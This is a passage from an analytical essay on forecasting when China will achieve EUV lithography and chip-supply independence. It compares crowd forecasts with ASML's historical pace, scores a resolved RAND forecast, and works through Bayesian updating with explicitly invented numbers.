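ASML's history shows how much the choice of event matters. AI Futures Project matched China's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008, then estimated when China would reach 5 nm production by assuming it would progress at ASML's pace. The next table applies the same method to three earlier milestones.

| Event | ASML and its customers | China at the same pace | Closest crowd forecast |
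|---|---|---|---|
| Full prototype | 2010 | 2027–2029 | Median of May 2027 |
| Machine for high-volume production | 2017 | 2034–2036 | 45% before 2030 |
| First volume production with EUV | 2019 | 2036–2038 | 87% before 2033 |
| Volume production at 5 nm | 2020 | 2037–2039 | None |

"Chinese EUV" could therefore arrive in 2027 or 2039 without anyone changing their mind about how fast China is moving.

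The May 2027 forecast from Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) fits ASML's pace quite well if a prototype is enough. The question depends on the phrase "fully functional", which forecasters may interpret differently. In August 2025 their combined forecast gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen by mid-September. Few forecasters can have expected a production machine within weeks, so some were probably counting a laboratory machine that might already exist. The 90% probability for a marketed machine is also compatible with slow progress, because ASML was shipping EUV machines to customers nine years before anyone used them in volume production.

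The 87% is much harder to reconcile. Dropping the requirement for 5 nm brings the ASML-based date forward by only one year. To reach volume production on its own machines before 2033, China would have to do in about eight years what took ASML and its customers 11 to 13. It might manage that with stolen designs, experienced engineers and far more public money, but an 87% probability would make it close to certain. Imported machines could add a few percentage points, but not many unless the allies' ban on EUV sales breaks down or China gains control of Taiwan's fabs.

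Forecasters still disagree widely even when they agree on which event they are predicting. If the crowd is 87% sure of volume production before 2033, its median date is probably around 2030, at least six years earlier than ASML's pace would suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, like the crowd, expects such tools by 2030, though "advanced" could include immersion DUV. UBS, however, thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce.

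RAND's 45% probability that China will build a fast chipmaking machine before 2030, not counting prototypes, also looks high. At ASML's pace, that would take until the mid-2030s. The rules for this question are clear enough that its wording explains very little of the difference.

### Scoring the forecast for 2026

RAND's immersion DUV question is the only one in the first table whose deadline has passed. RAND never planned to score it, because the people who wanted the forecasts were interested in a longer period. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, and its archive of 298 scored questions doesn't include this one. Anyone who wants to know how it turned out has to apply the question's criteria to the evidence themselves.

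Almost certainly, no Chinese immersion machine beyond the prototype stage managed 140 wafers an hour in 2025. SMIC was testing a machine that year, but a prototype doesn't count. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the first units from a production run were due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026, for validation rather than volume output. A secret machine that met the threshold in 2025 is conceivable, but there is no sign of one.

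The usual measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better. RAND's crowd gave 37% and the result was no, so it scored 0.37², or about 0.14. That is better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always scores, but the crowd would have scored 0.06 if it had stayed at the 25% it gave in early November.

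Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, turn the score into a percentage by subtracting its square root from one. A forecaster who always says 50% then gets 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. RAND's crowd gets 63% for this question. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, average 70.6% on the ForecastBench benchmark, but they answered many questions of varying difficulty, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

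One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who had given the DUV machine a 5% chance would have put 95% on "no", while the crowd put 63% on it, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by only 0.95 to 0.63, or about 1.5 to 1. It would take eight results like this in a row to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, and the questions would have to be independent. Questions about Chinese lithography rarely are, because the same few companies and laboratories decide most of them.

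A second case shows how an average can mislead. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022), 60 forecasters gave a 3% chance that the company would add one to its website that year. It didn't, so the crowd scored 0.0009. Averaging this with the score on the DUV question gives 0.07, which looks impressive, but the forecasters could check the website and had little reason to expect a change.

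Larger sets of forecasts have scored worse. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, scored 743 of its staff's predictions and got 0.217, only somewhat better than chance. Its staff were generally well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but they were overconfident when they gave 90% or more. Metaculus found a score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI. As Metaculus argues, this is clearly better than a coin flip, but the margin is small.

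Another Metaculus forecast about Chinese fabs gives a more specific reason for caution. In autumn 2024, Metaculus put a 70% chance on a Chinese fab fitting more than 150 million transistors into a square millimetre by 2027. By June 2026 that had dropped to 21%. SMIC's densest process in mass production reaches about 113 million. If the answer turns out to be no, the 2024 forecast will score 0.49, nearly twice as bad as a coin flip. This is only one more case, but it concerns the same industry and website as the 87% and would be wrong in the same direction, so a forecaster should probably give the 87% less weight.

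### A worked example with invented numbers

A forecaster has to combine several beliefs to get from lithography to the outcomes for the whole industry. Every figure in this example is invented. The example covers chips at 5 nm and below at the end of 2035 and excludes the possibility of war.

Suppose the chance that China has good enough lithography machines of its own, in volume, is 0.35. If it does, the chance that it also makes enough high-bandwidth memory is 0.8. If it has both, the chance that it has all the remaining tools, materials and software is 0.7. The chance of a complete Chinese chain is then:

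0.35 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.196

Suppose also that there is a 0.7 chance the allies decide together, whether or not China has a complete chain. Multiplying the chances gives the probabilities of four outcomes. The fifth, a sole producer, gets zero here because it would probably take a war.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One allied bloc | 0.804 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Allies apart | 0.804 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
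| Two blocs | 0.196 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| China and separate allies | 0.196 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

This forecaster would give 80% to "only the allied countries have a complete chain", which is true in the first two rows, but 56% to "only one bloc has it", because in the second row the allies have a complete chain without acting as a bloc. The forecaster would give zero to "only China has it" and nearly 100% to "the production steps take place in several countries". A newspaper could report any of these four numbers in a story about whether AI chip production will stay concentrated.

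The memory figure of 0.8 applies only if China has already mastered lithography. In that case China would have a lot of money, skilled engineers and fabs willing to test domestic tools, so its chances in memory would be good too. Someone who estimated the other steps without assuming success in lithography might put memory at 0.5 and the remaining steps at 0.4. Multiplying those by 0.35 gives 0.07, barely a third of the right answer. People who multiply separate guesses for a dozen necessary steps usually make this mistake and end up far too confident that China will fail.

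Allied unity may also depend on China's progress. If China could make everything itself, the Dutch government would have less reason to give up sales to maintain a ban that no longer worked. Suppose the chance of the allies deciding together were 0.75 without a complete Chinese chain and 0.5 with one. The overall chance would still be about 0.7, but "two blocs" would fall from 0.14 to 0.10, and "China and separate allies" would rise from 0.06 to 0.10.

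The date matters even more. The same forecaster might give lithography a probability of 0.05 for 2030 and 0.65 for 2040. With the other two figures unchanged, the chance of a complete Chinese chain would be 3% in 2030 and 36% in 2040. The other two figures should also rise with time, which would widen the difference. A reader planning for 2040 would want to see the 36%, because "China will probably fail to build its own supply chain" could be a fair summary of all three forecasts.

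It would also be wrong to use the Metaculus figure of 87% for lithography, the hardest step. Even if that forecast is accurate, a fab could satisfy the Metaculus question with a foreign machine. Using the figure would raise the chance of a complete chain from 20% to 49%. Using a forecast for a prototype would be worse, because a Chinese prototype in 2030 might lead to nothing usable by 2035.

Forecasters who want to include a war can repeat the steps assuming one has happened, then average the two sets of results, weighted by how likely they think a war is. They should also try different inputs. If the lithography probability is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of the complete chain is between 11% and 28%, so reporting 19.6% would imply too much precision.

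### When news should change an estimate

The size of a change should depend on how much more likely the news would be if the forecast event were coming than if it weren't. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, using odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no):

new odds = old odds × (chance of this news if yes ÷ chance of this news if no)

This example starts from an invented 35% probability of Chinese lithography by 2035, which is odds of about 0.54. The ratios below are also invented, and the last column keeps the other two steps at 0.8 and 0.7.

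| News about Chinese EUV | Ratio | Lithography by 2035 | Complete chain by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a supposed machine spreads online | 1.1 | 37% | 21% |
| The prototype makes working chips by the end of 2028 | 2 | 52% | 29% |
| 2028 ends without working chips | 0.6 | 24% | 14% |
| A fab sells chips made on Chinese machines, and outsiders confirm it | 10 | 84% | 47% |

In 2025 a picture of a Chinese machine marked "EUV" spread on TikTok and X, and many people concluded that mass production was close. heise online's *Lithography systems* doubted the claim that production would start in 2026. A picture like that would be almost as likely to appear if China were ten years from success, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Announcements of fine resolution are only slightly better evidence because, as CSIS points out, a production machine also has to be fast.

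The two rows about 2028 go together, because anyone who would raise an estimate if the prototype worked has to lower it if the deadline passes quietly. The second step is easy to forget, since a missed deadline usually doesn't make the news. The ratio for silence is no lower than 0.6 because the team might make a working chip and tell nobody, which makes silence weaker evidence of failure.

AI Futures Project advises watching fabs more than toolmakers. If SMIC put many Chinese machines into its production lines, that would matter far more than another announced breakthrough, because SMIC loses money when a machine ruins wafers. A forecaster who already expected 20 Chinese immersion machines in 2027 should change the forecast very little when the machines arrive, and should count ten articles that repeat one anonymous source as a single piece of evidence.

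Some news affects more than one step. If the MATCH Act became law, a forecaster should revise both the chance that the allies decide together and the chance of Chinese lithography. For 2035, the first might fall and the second might rise, although the act is meant to do the opposite.
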